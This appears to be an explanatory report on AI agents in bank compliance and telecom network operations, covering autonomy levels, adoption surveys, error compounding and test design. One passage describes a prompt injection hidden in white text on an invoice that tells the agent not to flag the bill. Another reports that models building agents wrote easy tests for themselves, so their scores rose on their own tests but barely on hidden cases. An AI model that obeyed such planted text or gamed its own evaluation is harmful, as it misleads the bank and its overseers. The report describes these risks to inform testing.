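# AI agents in bank compliance review and telecom network operation: reliability, oversight and responsibility for errors

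## What the agents do in banks and telecom networks

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to choose steps toward a goal and software tools to carry them out. Banks use agents in compliance review, which means checking documents, customers and transactions against the law and the bank's own rules. Telecom operators use them to monitor networks, diagnose faults and sometimes repair them.

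### Scripts, chatbots and agents

An AI agent runs in a loop. As Observer's *Banking’s Next Interface Isn’t an App. It’s an A.I. Agent* (2026) describes it, the model reasons about the task, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step, until the task is complete. A tool can be any software the model can call, such as a customer search or a command that opens a case. A chatbot, by contrast, answers a question and stops, while a fixed script runs the same steps in the same order every time. A bank's script might copy addresses from a form into a database each night, and if someone redesigns the form, the script fails or copies the wrong field.

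When a customer disputes a card payment, a chatbot can explain the refund policy. In an example from Hindustan Times' *Banking's next big thing isn't about which AI platform or tools*, an agent opens the dispute, verifies the transaction, applies the policy, routes the case for approval where necessary and tells the customer the outcome.

*Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from the mobile operators' alliance NGMN, makes a similar distinction between rule-based automation and agents in telecom networks. Rule-based automation works well on repetitive tasks with clear boundaries, but when a fault falls outside the rules, staff have to reassess it and write more scripts. An agent can take a broad instruction, such as holding the network's delay at 15 milliseconds, and work out the short-term steps as conditions change. NGMN expects agents to use the existing scripts and controllers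 as tools, not to replace them.

This flexibility makes agents less predictable. The IT services company Cognizant notes in *Scaling AI in banking* that a hundred fixed bots behave predictably because each does its task the same way every time. Agents' behavior varies from run to run, and when several agents work together, small uncertainties can compound.

### Working across systems, and changing them

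Much of the appeal comes from cross-system agents, which read from or act on several separate systems. In a bank, these systems might be a contract store, a payment ledger and a case file. In a telecom network, they are usually "domains": the radio network that connects phones to masts, the transport network that carries traffic between sites, and the core network that manages subscribers and connections. The evidence for one problem is often spread across several systems. Working across them also creates more room for error, since an agent that matches the wrong customer record at the start will carry that mistake into every later lookup. NGMN warns that an improvement within one network domain may make another worse.

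An agent with read access can look things up, while one with write access can change records, settings or equipment. If an agent with read access makes a mistake, nothing changes until someone acts on its answer, though a busy reviewer may well do that. With write access, the error takes effect at once, and the agent's next step may build on it. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an unexpected action in pursuit of the assigned goal can be hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can compound while the agent keeps working.

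Observer's rule for agents in finance is to "read broadly, act narrowly". The brokerage Robinhood, for instance, lets a customer's agent see the whole portfolio but trade only with money set aside for it. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, says that besides considering an agent's capabilities, a bank has to establish how much to delegate, what the consequences of errors would be and who can intervene.

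Telecom operators have their own reason to be cautious about write access. TM Forum, the industry body that maintains the main scale of network autonomy, reports in *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* that the overwhelming majority of network outages come from human error during changes. TM Forum treats this as an argument for automation, which could prevent many of these errors, but it is also a reason to be careful with any change, whether a person or an agent makes it.

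### The bank tasks

Banks run "know your customer" checks to establish who a customer is and how much risk the relationship carries. For example, a bakery might apply for a business account and name two owners. The agent searches the company register, finds only one of them, and asks an analyst to resolve the discrepancy.

An alert is a transaction, customer or network event that a monitoring system has flagged for investigation. A typical bank alert might concern a student's account that normally receives a small monthly wage but has just received nine cash deposits in a week. The agent gathers the account history and any earlier alerts, then drafts a note recommending that an investigator close the case or take it further.

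News screening, or "adverse media" screening, means searching for reports that link customers to crime or corruption. Most of the difficulty is in telling apart people with the same name. If a newspaper reports that a Maria Santos was convicted of fraud and the bank has eleven customers with that name, the agent has to compare ages, towns and employers before it flags anyone.

In contract and bill review, an agent compares the terms a supplier or customer agreed to with the amount charged. For example, if a contract sets a rate of $40 an hour and the invoice lists $44, the agent has to find the right clause, check for a later amendment and report the difference. JPMorgan's contract agents, discussed in the next section, do this kind of work.

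### The network tasks

Monitoring comes first, because network equipment produces more alarms in a day than control-room staff can read. When a mast near a stadium slows down on a Saturday afternoon, the agent has to work out whether the cause is a match-day crowd or failing hardware. Root-cause analysis is the search for the fault that produced the symptoms, such as one cut cable that made forty masts drop out together. Remediation repairs the fault or restores service, for example by sending traffic over another cable while a crew mends the broken one. Deutsche Telekom's agents, which a later section covers, work on faults in a live network.

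One system in Australia covers all three tasks for a single problem. Certain weather bends radio signals and degrades the fixed wireless service of the operator NBN Co. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026), the supplier Ericsson described an agent that predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, then generates and carries out a fix. It can also reverse the change (a rollback). No person intervenes "in the standard operational flow", but this phrase does not specify how often events fall outside that flow.

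TM Forum's *From ideas to impact* (2026), an awards announcement, reports that the Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison processes 126,000 anomalies a month, diagnoses them with more than 90% accuracy and resolves over 80% of faults autonomously. If the accuracy figure covers every anomaly, up to 12,600 diagnoses a month could be wrong.

### Precision and recall

An overall accuracy figure can mislead when real problems are rare. Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts, 20 of which involve real wrongdoing. An agent escalates 50 alerts, and 15 of those involve real wrongdoing.

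Suppose a bank has 20 customers with real problems, and an agent flags 50 customers, including 15 of those 20. Recall is the share of real problems that a check finds, which here is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems, which here is 15 out of 50, or 30%. The agent has missed five cases and sent investigators after 35 innocent customers.

Precision and recall are each easy to improve at the other's expense. Escalating all 1,000 alerts would give perfect recall but only 2% precision. An agent that closed every alert would be 98% accurate, because 980 of them are false alarms, but it would miss all 20 real cases.

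### The TM Forum autonomy levels

Telecom operators rate how automated their networks are on a scale from 0 to 5. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) divides network work into five activities: setting the goal, noticing what is happening, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The level depends on which activities people do and which the system does.

- Level 0, manual operation. The system helps with monitoring, but people carry out every task that responds to changing conditions.
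- Level 1, assisted operation. The system runs specific, repetitive subtasks that staff have configured in advance. People do all the analysis and make all the decisions.
- Level 2, partial autonomy. For certain equipment under certain conditions, the system measures, acts and measures again, following fixed rules. People still make the decisions, but they share the analysis with the system.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The system senses changes in real time and adjusts itself within some network domains, under policies that staff can reprogram. People and the system share the decisions.
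- Level 4, high autonomy. The system works across domains and acts on predictions as well as on current faults. It handles everything from noticing to carrying out, while people keep a share in setting the goals.
- Level 5, full autonomy. The system does all of this, including setting goals, for every service and domain throughout the life of the network.

Levels 1 to 4 apply only to "select scenarios". A scenario is one type of operation in one domain, such as fault management in the radio network, so an operator can be at Level 4 in one scenario and Level 1 in another. A level describes who does the work, not how often the work is right. It is also a poor indicator of whether an operator uses AI agents, since an operator can reach Level 3 with programmed policies and no language model.

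### How far adoption has gone

TM Forum's most optimistic figure is its count of Level 4 certificates. In TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026), its chief executive reported 53 at 20 operators, up from 15 at six operators a year earlier, with 87% of the 53 in Asia. Each certificate covers a scenario, sometimes only part of one. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* reports that the Malaysian operator DNB earned Level 4 for three of the five fault categories in its radio network, although DNB says those three make up 98% of its day-to-day incidents. Some totals also include lower levels, as the 48 certificates that TM Forum (2025) announced included awards at Levels 2 and 3.

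Results differ in surveys that cover the whole operator. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year before, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, produced with TM Forum, 200 telecom executives in six countries classified their organisations in 2025. Only 6% reported a highly autonomous (Level 4) network, and the average level across network domains was 1.9.

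| Level | Operators in 2025 | Expected in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0% |
| 1 | 31% | 6% |
| 2 | 35% | 31% |
| 3 | 22% | 39% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% |
| 5 | 0% | 4% |

(The columns come to slightly more than 100%, presumably through rounding.)

The wording of the question probably explains a good part of the gap between surveys. Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* reports that 20% of operators said they had reached Level 4 or 5 in select domains. The samples differ, so the comparison with IBM's 6% is loose, but asking about select domains should produce a higher figure.

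Accenture's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Tejas Rao, a managing director at the consultancy, told the trade press that roughly 79% of operators were at Level 0 or Level 1, according to Fierce Network's *Accenture*. IBM's respondents put 38% there. Accenture's later report, *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026), draws on a survey of 250 executives in January and February 2026 and does not repeat the 79%. It places most operators in the "intermediate stages" of the scale, which does not seem to describe Levels 0 and 1. It also describes Levels 4 and 5 as "conditional to highly autonomous", but TM Forum uses those names for Levels 3 and 4, so it is unclear how closely Accenture's respondents followed TM Forum's definitions.

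It seems fairly safe to say that most operators are at Level 2 or below, since the other surveys agree reasonably well on this. IBM's figures put 73% of operators there, and TM Forum's imply 79%. Accenture's figure is also 79%, but for a different set of levels. The research group GSMA Intelligence found that more than two thirds had not progressed beyond Level 2, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. Only Accenture's figures support the stronger claim that most operators are at Level 0 or 1.

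All of these surveys rely on companies' own reports, and the formal assessments have also relied on self-scoring. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* analysed self-assessments by 45 operators from 2024 to 2026. The average score for the scenarios they tested rose by about 1.1 points between 2024 and 2025, to 3.7, but most operators worldwide remained around Level 1 or 2 across their whole networks. Operators choose which scenarios to test and tend to start with the more attainable ones. Network change management, the category closest to write access, averaged 1.9. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum has found its own assessment tool too subjective.

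Operating logs are firmer evidence than questionnaires, but assessments have only just begun to use them. In November 2026 China Unicom completed what Adnkronos' *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026) describes as the first commercial assessment of a core network using live operating data. China Unicom scored 3.8 for fault management, and the assessors verified that 98.3% of diagnoses succeeded. The announcement is promotional and covers only one type of work at one operator.

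None of this measures the use of AI agents specifically. Most respondents to TM Forum's survey were still planning to introduce AI agents, which the industry calls agentic AI, into network operations.

Banks have no common scale for comparing their use of agents. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, advise scepticism about banks' adoption claims because the industry has neither a clear definition nor a way to gauge the return on investment. The available figures support that scepticism. Cognizant cites University of Cambridge research in which 52% of financial institutions were "actively adopting" agentic AI. Hindustan Times reports, without naming a source, that 31% of institutions have moved from pilots into real implementation. A bank with one trial and a bank with agents in every compliance team could both count as "actively adopting",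 and banks may differ on whether a chatbot is an agent. Neither figure measures how many agents are handling live compliance cases.

### Two regulated industries with different kinds of error

Banks and telecom operators are both regulated, and both run on old systems that have been connected piecemeal. Cognizant describes banks with decades of siloed data and connections added one process at a time. In TM Forum's survey, 60% of respondents rated integration across network domains as very challenging, and TM Forum names the operators' many legacy systems as a main reason. An agent in either setting has to work with records that may be incomplete or contradict each other. Its mistakes can lead a bank to miss money laundering and be fined, or cause a network failure that cuts off emergency calls.

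Errors tend to show sooner in telecom networks than in bank compliance review. If a bank's agent wrongly closes an alert about a money launderer's account, nothing breaks and the customer does not complain. The bank may learn of the mistake months later, from an audit or a police request, when the money has already gone. If a telecom operator's agent sends a bad setting to a central router, customers can lose service within seconds. The operator finds out almost immediately and can often roll the change back, but only after the disruption has begun.

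A bank mostly has to find its agent's errors by rechecking cases that nobody has complained about, while a telecom operator has to contain the damage before a person has time to react. There are exceptions. A customer whose account the bank has wrongly frozen will call within the hour, and a bad setting on a backup link can go unnoticed until the main link fails.

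## How an agent reviews contracts, bills and customer files

To find an agent's errors, a bank has to know at which steps they tend to occur. The agent follows much the same steps for a supplier's bill as for a customer file. It collects the documents, extracts their data into fields, matches names and accounts across systems, finds the clause or rule that applies, compares it with the facts and drafts a finding. It then passes the finding to a person or closes the case.

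### Fixed or free order, one agent or several

In one approach that Deloitte describes, the agent follows the bank's written procedure step by step. An agent that plans its own steps instead is more flexible but can leave out a check. *How Retail Banks Can Put AI Agents to Work* (Riemer, Pauly and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the consultancy BCG and OpenAI, gives the example of an agent that reviews a credit application and makes every lookup correctly, but concentrates on the applicant's income and never checks the credit history. The omission is hard to spot in the log because every entry is correct. Most compliance reviews have a known list of required checks, so it seems sensible to fix the list and let the agent decide only how to carry out each check.

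The choice between one agent and several is partly a matter of cost. Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, compared four designs on 10,000 company filings to the US securities regulator. Each design had to extract 25 fields, such as net income, board size and the chief executive's salary. In the fixed sequence, each agent hands its work to the next. In the parallel design, agents read different parts of the filing at the same time and another agent merges the results. The supervisor design sends doubtful fields back for a second reading, and the self-checking design adds a verifier that can send the draft back up to three times. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the five models:

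| Design | Field score (F1) | Filings with all 25 fields right | Cost per filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 0.903 | 64.8% | $0.19 |
| Parallel | 0.914 | 67.2% | $0.22 |
| Supervisor | 0.929 | 71.8% | $0.26 |
| Self-checking | 0.943 | 75.8% | $0.43 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect. All five models date from 2024, and current models would probably score higher. The ranking of the designs is therefore more useful than the scores themselves. The test accepted any number within 2% of the true value, which is too loose for checking a bill.

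Adding agents helps little unless some of them check the others' work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that agents working independently corrected none of each other's errors and, as a group, made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent.

### Collecting the documents

Companies tend to keep many versions of the same agreement. A legal officer at the drug company Organon estimated that 10 to 15 versions of each contract template were in circulation there, according to Thomson Reuters.

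An agent often finds documents with a search tool that ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question. Such a tool is poor at telling versions of a document apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that if a policy changes from 30 days to 60 days, both versions look almost equally relevant. The agent may well read the outdated one. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a search system that tracks how documents change. The system correctly answered 90% of a set of questions about document versions, compared with 58% for ordinary search.

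A bank can also control what the agent can see. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a document store that hides drafts, returns the latest approved version by default and logs which version the agent read. For bills, though, the latest version may be wrong, because an invoice for work done in March falls under the terms in force in March, even if the parties have since agreed a new rate. The agent therefore needs the date of the work to pick the right version.

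A search tool cannot find an amendment that someone agreed to by email and never filed. An agent can at most list the documents that appear to be missing, so that a person can ask for them.

### Reading the documents into fields

The agent next extracts fields from each document, such as the supplier's name, date, currency, quantity and rate. Errors in currencies and units are hard to notice because the wrong reading often looks normal. An amount in Singapore dollars can be read as US dollars, "1.250" on a German bill can be read as 1.25 instead of 1,250, and a daily rate can be entered as an hourly one.

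*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports a small trial in which agents matched nine invoices from three suppliers to an expense summary. The agents that read the invoices made three errors, and separate checking agents caught all three. Without those checks, each error would have produced a correctly formatted table with missing values in important fields, which the next program would have accepted.

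The verifier in Kulkarni and Kulkarni's self-checking design tests whether dates and amounts have a valid format, whether related figures agree, and whether the source text supports each value. On a bill, a check that figures agree would multiply the quantity by the rate and compare the result with the line total. This catches a misread digit but not a wrong currency, because the arithmetic is the same in any currency.

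### Matching names and accounts

The contract store, the payment ledger and the customer file may each spell a name differently. An agent that matches names too loosely will merge the records of two customers who share a name, while one that matches too strictly will treat one company as two and miss some of its payments. A tax number, account number or date of birth is more reliable evidence than a name, and an agent that has only a name should pass the case to a person.

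*Banking on change*, a press release on windpress.info, describes an agent that repairs payment instructions at the bank BNY. The agent has to work out, for example, whether "York" means a place in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code against anti-money-laundering requirements and submits the corrected payment to a person.

An agent can find the right customer's file and still read outdated information. Nie, Liu and Wang (2025) note in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* that banks have traditionally recorded a customer's occupation and risk rating when the account opens and then often left them unchanged for years. The agent may find the right Maria Santos, for example, but read that she is a student when she no longer is one.

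### Finding the clause and comparing it with the facts

An amendment may change only one number in a sixty-page contract. To find the rule that applies, the agent has to read the original contract and then apply every amendment in the order they took effect. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) treats merging amendments into a master contract as a separate challenge for language models.

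The designer also has to choose whether the agent works from the quoted text or a summary. Summaries take less computing power to process, but they tend to lose details a bill depends on, such as "excluding travel time". Even a system that compares clauses directly can miss small changes. The contract tool in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) had trouble detecting an increased budget or a moved milestone date. For bills, it seems better to quote the clause word for word and let ordinary code do the arithmetic. A summary can still give the reviewer an overview.

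### Drafting the finding and handing it over

A usable finding cites the document, the version, the clause and the ledger entry behind each claim. Language models sometimes invent citations, including clause numbers that do not exist. Software can catch many of these by checking that the quoted words appear in the cited document, but this check will miss a genuine quotation from a superseded contract.

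Suppliers and customers write many of the documents, and any of these could contain a hidden instruction to the agent. An invoice might say, in white text on a white background, that the bank has already approved it and that the reader should not flag it. A person would not see the text, but the model receives it along with the bank's instructions and may follow it. Filters can remove some of these instructions. The damage also depends on what the agent has permission to do.

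The agent then passes the case on or closes it, under approval rules that a later section covers. In Riemer and colleagues' design for credit applications, the agent only prepares a summary, and a person reviews the case before the bank approves or declines. It helps if the agent can also leave a case open. In the trial with nine invoices, one bill for $425 had no matching payment because the payment was due in the next period, so an agent that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" would have got it wrong.

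### A supplier's bill, worked through

Suppose a security company bills a bank $12,800 for 400 hours of guarding in June, at $32 an hour. The contract sets the rate at $30, but an amendment raises it to $32 for work from 16 June onward. The timesheet shows 200 hours before that date and 200 from then on. The bank's payment ledger shows that the bank has already paid $5,000 toward the June work.

The agent finds the contract and the amendment under the supplier's account number, reads the rates and dates, and finds the earlier payment in the ledger. It splits the month at 16 June. The first 200 hours come to $6,000 and the second 200 to $6,400, so the correct total is $12,400 and the supplier has overcharged by $400. Subtracting the earlier payment leaves $7,400 owed. In its draft, the agent quotes the rate clause and the amendment's start date, cites the ledger entry, and recommends that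 the bank pay $7,400 and tell the supplier why.

| The agent's error | Payment it recommends | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7,400 | Correct |
| Misses the amendment | $7,000 | Underpays by $400 |
| Overlooks the amendment's start date | $7,800 | Overpays by $400 |
| Misses the earlier payment | $12,400 | Overpays by $5,000 |

The supplier will probably complain if the bank underpays but has less reason to mention an overpayment. An agent that overlooks both the start date and the earlier payment approves the invoice as it stands, and the file appears to contain no errors.

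In a similar test task from *Skill2Env* (2026), a supplier has charged a rate of 450 euros on a 2024 bill, and the folder contains a rate notice that seems to justify it but took effect only in January 2025. The supplier has also billed 26 days in a quarter when the contract allows 24. The customer has already paid both invoices in full, so the agent has to recommend recovering the overpayment. The grader gives credit for explaining why the notice does not apply and deducts marks for invented findings.

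*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a case in which a system checked an invoice for $47,832.15 against a service agreement. A planner split the work into eight actions, and five agents voted on each. All five agreed on the first six. On the seventh, one agent added up a column incorrectly, so the system brought in more agents, and the correct total won by eight votes to one. The system found an overcharge of $234.18, caused by the wrong service tier being applied. This is a single case, reported by the system's developers, and a spreadsheet formula would have calculated the disputed total at much lower cost.

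### JPMorgan's LAW system

JPMorgan's AI research group built LAW (Legal Agentic Workflows) to answer questions about contracts between US investment funds and the custodian banks that hold their assets (Watson, Cho and colleagues, *LAW*, 2024). It is an early example of a bank publishing the design and test results of a contract agent. The group used 17,831 contracts from 23 years of public regulatory filings.

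A user names a fund, trust or custodian and a task, such as finding termination dates. A language model writes a short program that calls ready-made tools in the right order. Before the program runs, the system checks its syntax and confirms that every tool it calls exists. If the program fails, the system sends the error message to the model, which tries again.

The tools do most of the document work. One extracts dates and distinguishes between the day a contract was signed, the day it took effect and the day the original contract took effect. Another uses those dates to tell a master contract from an amendment. A contract with the same effective date as the original is the master. Otherwise, the tool searches for the master by matching dates and parties. A third calculates when a contract ends by adding its duration to its effective date.

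The researchers tested LAW on 720 queries and compared it with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which received a small set of contracts directly. For the retrieval tasks, they measured the share of correct answers that each system found:

| What the user asked for | GPT-3.5 Turbo | LAW |
|---|---|---|
| Termination dates | 2.5% | 95.4% |
| Names of the parties | 16.3% | 100.0% |
| Dates the original contracts took effect | 36.2% | 93.3% |
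| Master agreements | 65.4% | 100.0% |
| Every contract of a fund, trust or custodian | 71.8% | 94.4% |

These figures are weak evidence of how accurately LAW reads contracts, because the researchers produced the answer key with hand-written scripts that called LAW's own tools. If the date tool misread a date, the answer key contained the same mistake and LAW scored a point for repeating it. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to test only whether the model called the right tools in the right order. The comparison also favoured LAW, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model in late 2024 and could take in only about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, while the average contract ran to 27,000.

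Some of LAW's components were much less accurate than its headline results. The tool that gives each contract section one of 20 labels, such as "fee schedule" or "termination", was right only 46% of the time. LAW also searches the text itself, so a wrong label does not always lead to the wrong clause. The researchers scored clause summaries and comparisons by how similar their wording was to a reference text, so a summary with one wrong date can still score well. The comparison agent repeatedly summarises long sections before comparing them, which could erase an amendment that changes a single word. A small pilot with human users gave comparable results, but only on shorter contracts.

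Little is known about LAW's later use. Deloitte writes that LAW has been helping the bank's legal team process documents "with 92.9% accuracy". In the original paper, 92.9 is the gap in percentage points between LAW and GPT-3.5 Turbo on termination dates. Deloitte appears to have misread the figure, so its claim about live use may also be unreliable. JPMorgan has since described other agents. One, covered in the Risk.net article *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows*, is a customer onboarding system that should cut a process of up to five days to less than a minute. Quartz (2026) quotes JPMorgan's chief analytics officer on agents that can run for an hour or two across several programs. It is unclear whether either project draws on LAW.

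### What banks report from live use

BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* describes the bank's Contract Review Assistant, which compares negotiated agreements with the bank's own standards and with changing regulations. OpenAI (2025), which supplies models to BNY, reports that the assistant cut legal review from four hours to one across more than 3,000 supplier agreements a year. If those times are averages, the bank saves about 9,000 hours a year. Neither source reports how many problems the assistant misses, and the time saved is not evidence of accuracy, because a lawyer who spends one hour on a contract instead of four also has less time to notice a mistake.

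Bank of Singapore (2025) describes its agent, which drafts reports on how wealthy customers made their money. A relationship manager gathers and uploads documents such as tax notices, payslips and company filings. The agent reads them, checks the customer's account of their wealth against benchmarks for salaries and company revenue, and writes the report. The manager corrects the draft and sends it to an internal review team. The bank reports that writing a report now takes an hour instead of ten days and that accuracy has "substantially improved", but gives no figure for accuracy.

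Its parent company, OCBC (2026), has since introduced a broader system called HELIOS, which collects and checks much of the information before a banker approaches the prospective customer. It flags gaps so the banker can ask for what is missing. OCBC says an account can now open in 15 business days, against an industry median of about six weeks, and that bankers and review teams remain ultimately accountable for decisions. The bank also says in *Driving customer centricity through AI, Digital and Data* that the source-of-wealth agent keeps refining its behavior from past inputs. If so, the agent's test results may go out of date even when nobody deliberately changes the software.

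These accounts show that banks use agents on real files and that people still review the output, but they contain no error rates. The next section covers some results from banks that McKinsey has.

### How errors add up over six steps

Suppose each of the six steps from collecting the documents to drafting the finding is right 98% of the time, and an error at one step has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself six times:

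0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886

Around 114 files in every 1,000 would contain at least one error. Cutting that to 10 would require each step to be right about 99.83% of the time.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give pᵗ as the general formula for the probability that a model completes t steps without error, where p is the probability that it gets each step right. At 98% per step, the probability of an error-free run falls below one half at the 35th step. They note that this is a simplification, because it assumes that errors are independent, accuracy stays constant and the model never corrects itself.

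Errors often cluster in difficult documents. The fixed sequence in Kulkarni and Kulkarni's test had an F1 score of 0.903 per field. If errors had been independent, only about 8% of filings would have had all 25 fields right, but 65% did. The comparison is rough because F1 is not quite the same as accuracy per field, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that difference. Presumably some filings had confusing layouts that caused errors in many fields at once.

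By the same reasoning, 98% of files in the six-step example would be fully correct if all the errors fell in the same files, and 88% if no file contained more than one error. The 89% estimate is therefore close to the worst case, provided each step is right 98% of the time on live files.

That may not hold for long files. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up over many turns. Most models were almost perfect on the first word. Without reasoning before they answered, even the best model tested had less than a 50% chance of a correct run within 15 turns. Accuracy fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Models that reason before answering were largely unaffected by the planted mistakes, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, so long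 files are probably less of a concern with current agents.

Losing its place may be a more persistent problem for an agent. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), inserting extra blocks of text damaged a model's running count far more than its handling of each item. An agent with the same weakness could skip a line of a long invoice even if it read all the others correctly.

A second model used as a safeguard may also repeat the first model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same pattern between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, which come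 from different companies, though on only 46 questions.

Polling more models does not necessarily help. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

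Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models make the same mistake, since there are only a few wrong answers. In contract review, though, an old rate left in the folder could lead every model to the same wrong answer. A check that works differently is more likely to catch the mistake. Code can recalculate the total, a database query can confirm which amendment was in force, and a person can read the original contract instead of the agent's summary.

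## Testing an agent's accuracy in bank compliance work

Before an agent handles live files, a bank can run it on past cases and compare its findings with the answers people settled on. Researchers have published such tests for contract review, invoice checking, news screening and tracing stolen cryptocurrency. Scores range from nearly perfect to nearly zero, and much of the variation seems to come from the choice of cases and the quality of the answer key.

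### Choosing the cases

The people who build an agent should not write its final test, because they tend to make it too easy, and AI models do the same. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build agents for seven business tasks, including compliance review and invoice checking. The models could write practice tests to improve their agents, and the median practice test had only seven or eight cases. Almost two thirds of the builds reached a near-perfect score on their own test. In the Claude Opus 4.8 builds that the researchers examined more closely, agents gained an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests but only 3.2 points on the researchers' hidden cases. For invoice checking, the gain was 54.9 points on the model's own test and zero on the hidden one. A bank that buys an agent therefore has good reason to keep its test cases from the vendor.

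The agent should see each case as it stood on the day of the original decision. If the analyst's closing note is still in the file, the agent can copy the answer. Web searches can also leak answers, since an agent screening a customer in a 2023 case may find a news report of the customer's conviction in 2025. The bank can prevent this by saving the search results when the original decision is made and replaying them in the test.

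A test should include hard cases in roughly the proportion found in live work. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which an agent checks a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The company's written procedure requires a procurement review only for invoices of $50,000 or more, but the company has since lowered the limit to $25,000 without updating the procedure. The supplier's record is flagged for review, and the purchase order lists procurement approval as pending. The agent follows the outdated procedure and ignores the flag. An agent could check hundreds of routine invoices correctly and still fail on this one, so it makes sense to report a separate score for hard cases.

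Some test cases should be impossible to resolve from the customer's file. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in compliance work depends increasingly on recognising when not to trust machine output, and less on getting information faster. If a file contains two conflicting dates of birth and nothing to show which is correct, the agent should leave the case open and say why.

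When suspicious alerts are rare, it is also difficult to collect enough of them to measure recall precisely. If 2% of alerts are suspicious, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 suspicious ones. An agent that finds 19 of those has a measured recall of 95%, but its true recall could plausibly be between 76% and 99%. With 200 suspicious alerts and the same measured recall, the range narrows to between 91% and 97%. A bank can add extra suspicious cases to reach that number, as long as it then calculates precision using the proportions found in live work.

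### Settling the answers

The easiest way to test an agent is to compare its decisions with analysts' past decisions, but analysts make mistakes, and a bank seldom finds out whether an alert it closed was really harmless. A report to the authorities shows only that someone was suspicious of the customer.

Suppose a test set contains 200 truly suspicious alerts, of which analysts reported 160 and wrongly closed 40. Scored against the analysts' decisions, an agent that reports the same 160 gets perfect recall, although its real recall is 80%. A better agent that reports all 200 gets the same recall score but ranks lower overall, because its 40 additional correct reports count as false alarms.

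Blind double marking reduces this problem. Two experienced reviewers mark each case without seeing the original decision, the agent's answer or each other's answer, and a third reviewer settles any disagreement. This is expensive, so a bank might reserve it for the suspicious cases, the hard cases and a sample of the rest. Both reviewers can still be wrong, particularly when the file lacks the evidence that would reveal the crime.

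How often reviewers agree depends on what they are judging. In *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), nine experts marked 50 invoices from law firms. They agreed closely on which charges to dispute but much less on the reasons, where their agreement scored 0.331 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). If experts disagree this much, a test that accepts only one reason per charge will mark down some reasonable answers.

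Many researchers use language models as graders to save money. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a panel of models scored contract clauses that four models had drafted, and people rechecked about 10% of the results, including the most severe failures. Some rechecking by people seems essential, since a model may accept an error it would have made itself.

### Ten thousand alerts

A test of an agent that reviews alerts should report missed problems and false alarms separately. Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are truly suspicious. The agent escalates 95% of the suspicious alerts (its recall) and 10% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

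| | Suspicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Agent closes | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The agent finds 190 suspicious alerts, misses 10 and raises 980 false alarms. Its precision is:

190 / (190 + 980) ≈ 16%

When harmless alerts outnumber suspicious ones by 49 to 1, about five in six of the alerts an agent escalates are harmless, even with 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of only 10%. This is because 10% of the harmless alerts is about five times as many as 95% of the suspicious ones.

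A test set with equal numbers of suspicious and harmless alerts would hide this. With 200 of each, the same agent would find 190 suspicious alerts and raise only 20 false alarms, for a precision of 90%. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure, but the bank would get 16% in live use.

Catching every true case would raise the precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 66%. But the bank may care more about the ten missed cases than about precision, since even at 16% precision investigators have only 1,170 alerts to read instead of 10,000. Whether ten misses are acceptable depends partly on how many the analysts would have missed, so the bank should have analysts review the same cases under normal time pressure.

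### Contracts and bills

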